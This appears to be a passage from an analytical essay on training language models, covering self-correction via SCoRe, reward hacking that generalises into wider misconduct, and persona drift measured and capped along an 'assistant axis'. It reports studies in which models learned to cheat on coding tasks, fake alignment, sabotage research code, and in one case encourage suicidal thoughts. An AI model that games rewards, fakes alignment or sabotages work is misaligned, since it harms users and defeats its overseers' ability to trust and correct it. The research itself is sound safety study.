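In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had the model attempt each problem twice. After the first attempt, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to rewrite its solution, without revealing whether the answer was right. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on competition mathematics, as percentages of all problems.

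| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Supervised, on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model lost 11.2 points between attempts; after training, it gained 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

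Kumar and colleagues also tested whether practice on recorded mistakes is enough. During supervised training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting the new ones it was writing. In programming, the supervised model was nearly as good as the SCoRe model at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2 (59.8 against 60.6 per cent). When the two models revised their own programs for a different set of problems, revision lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 12.2.

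To train a model to abandon misconduct already in its record, a developer could plant records of sabotage in the training data and reward the model for stopping. If such training transfers as poorly as it did here, the model might learn to reject planted records but still continue sabotage it began itself.

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that student answers sampled once, before training, can work better than answers sampled afresh as the student changes. One possible reason is that distillation changes the student only slightly. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, the gap between student and teacher shrank by only about 20 per cent, so old answers may still resemble new ones. Training data may need to contain the kinds of mistakes the model makes, but it may not have to come from the model's latest version.

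Kumar and colleagues found that sampling from the current model was not enough. With ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which earned as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes would have. Their method, SCoRe, therefore begins with a stage that trains the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. It then adds a bonus proportional to the second attempt's reward minus the first's.

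As in CoinRun, the model learned an unintended policy that training rewarded as much as the intended one. The model was already training on text it had generated, so the cause was an ambiguous reward.

### What reinforcement learning leaves uncovered

Kumar and colleagues trained their model for only one round of correction, and warn that later rounds may not work as well. Agents can run much further beyond what they practiced in training. OpenAI has successfully trained models to remember instructions on long runs, which suggests that they had forgotten them partly because they lacked practice.

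Training can also cover a situation without teaching the model much about it. In standard reinforcement learning for language models, a single score at the end gives every token in the run the same credit, so a good recovery at turn 150 counts no more than a routine command at turn 3. Practice at recovery also becomes scarcer as the model improves. If a certain mistake occurs in one run in 100, then 10,000 training runs offer about 100 chances to learn from it, but only about one once training has cut the rate to one run in 10,000.

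When software summarizes an agent's history and restarts the agent from the summary, the new context is a kind of text that ordinary training doesn't include. Developers can train on the same kind of summaries, but this helps only if the reward depends on what the summaries preserve. For example, if a summary omits the user's instruction not to publish anything, training will penalize the omission only if the grader checks whether the agent published something.

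Training for groups of agents is harder still, because each agent's context depends on what all the others write. Training with four agents would give a model little practice in resisting a proposal that 500 agents have already accepted.

A developer could test how much coverage matters by training copies of one model with limits of 100, 200 and 400 turns, then running each for 1,000 turns. If the copies trained on longer runs start to drift later, coverage is a likely cause. If they all start at about turn 300, context length is a better explanation. Inserting the same bad turns into short runs would show how much of the drift comes from imitation.

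### Rewarding the wrong aim

On-policy training, in which a model practices on its own runs, makes the model better at whatever earns reward. If cheating earns reward, the training will strengthen cheating in the long contexts it was supposed to make safer. OpenAI's training records from before the Hugging Face incident fit this pattern.

At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real training tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that no grader had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage research code.

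Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. This supports the claim that bad behaviour persists in situations that corrective training doesn't cover. But the agent tasks resembled the setting where the model had learned to cheat, so the result fits Dubiński and colleagues' account of triggers equally well. More varied safety training helped, as one would expect on either account.

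Another remedy, which reveals more about the mechanism, was to describe cheating as acceptable in the training prompts. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The rewarded actions were the same, so they alone can't explain the wider misconduct. The prompts changed what cheating implied about the character doing it, as the persona selection model would predict. The experiment is stronger evidence than any transcript could be that the misconduct came from training. But it doesn't suggest that the model's own accumulating text was necessary, because training had already changed the weights.

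### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can also intervene on the persona itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, looking for a direction in each model's internal activity that measures how closely it keeps to the default assistant persona.

They first had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and jester, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. Another model checked whether each answer was in character. The researchers averaged the network's activity over the answers that were, separately for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

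$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A high value along v means the network's activity resembles its normal state as an assistant. Steering the models in the opposite direction made them more likely to claim another identity, and stronger steering made some of them write in a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues studied drift by running conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The target models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing them about their own nature.

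The users wrote half of each conversation, so the drift was only partly self-generated. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on its next reply. This suggests the models were mostly responding to what users had just said, with less of the gradual build-up seen in self-play. But the simulated users also reacted to the model's earlier replies, so those replies could have contributed to the drift indirectly. Repeating the conversations with the same user messages, but with neutral text in place of the model's earlier turns, would separate the effect of the user messages from that of the model's own replies.

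Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful replies on the next turn, between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance doesn't show which role the model is drifting toward. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the models in place with activation capping. At selected layers, the software changes the activity h as follows:

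$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here ⟨h,v⟩ is the position along the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 5 or higher, h stays the same.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without an overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Other settings involved a trade-off between safety and performance. The researchers chose the best settings using these same evaluations, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit. The four tests also don't measure whether capping harms legitimate role-play or fiction.

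The 60 per cent figure comes from prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models. The figure therefore measures resistance to users who deliberately try to change the model's character. The evidence on drift over many turns consists of case studies. In one, Llama moved away from the assistant end while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

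Capping shows that the network's position on the axis affects what it writes, which supports the persona accounts. It provides less evidence about why the position changed, because it applies the same correction whether the cause was the user, the model's own text or an aim learned in training. An agent that cheats for a high score while remaining polite and methodical might never leave the assistant end of the axis. Running capped and uncapped copies of such an agent on the same long tasks would show whether its misconduct depends on losing the assistant character.
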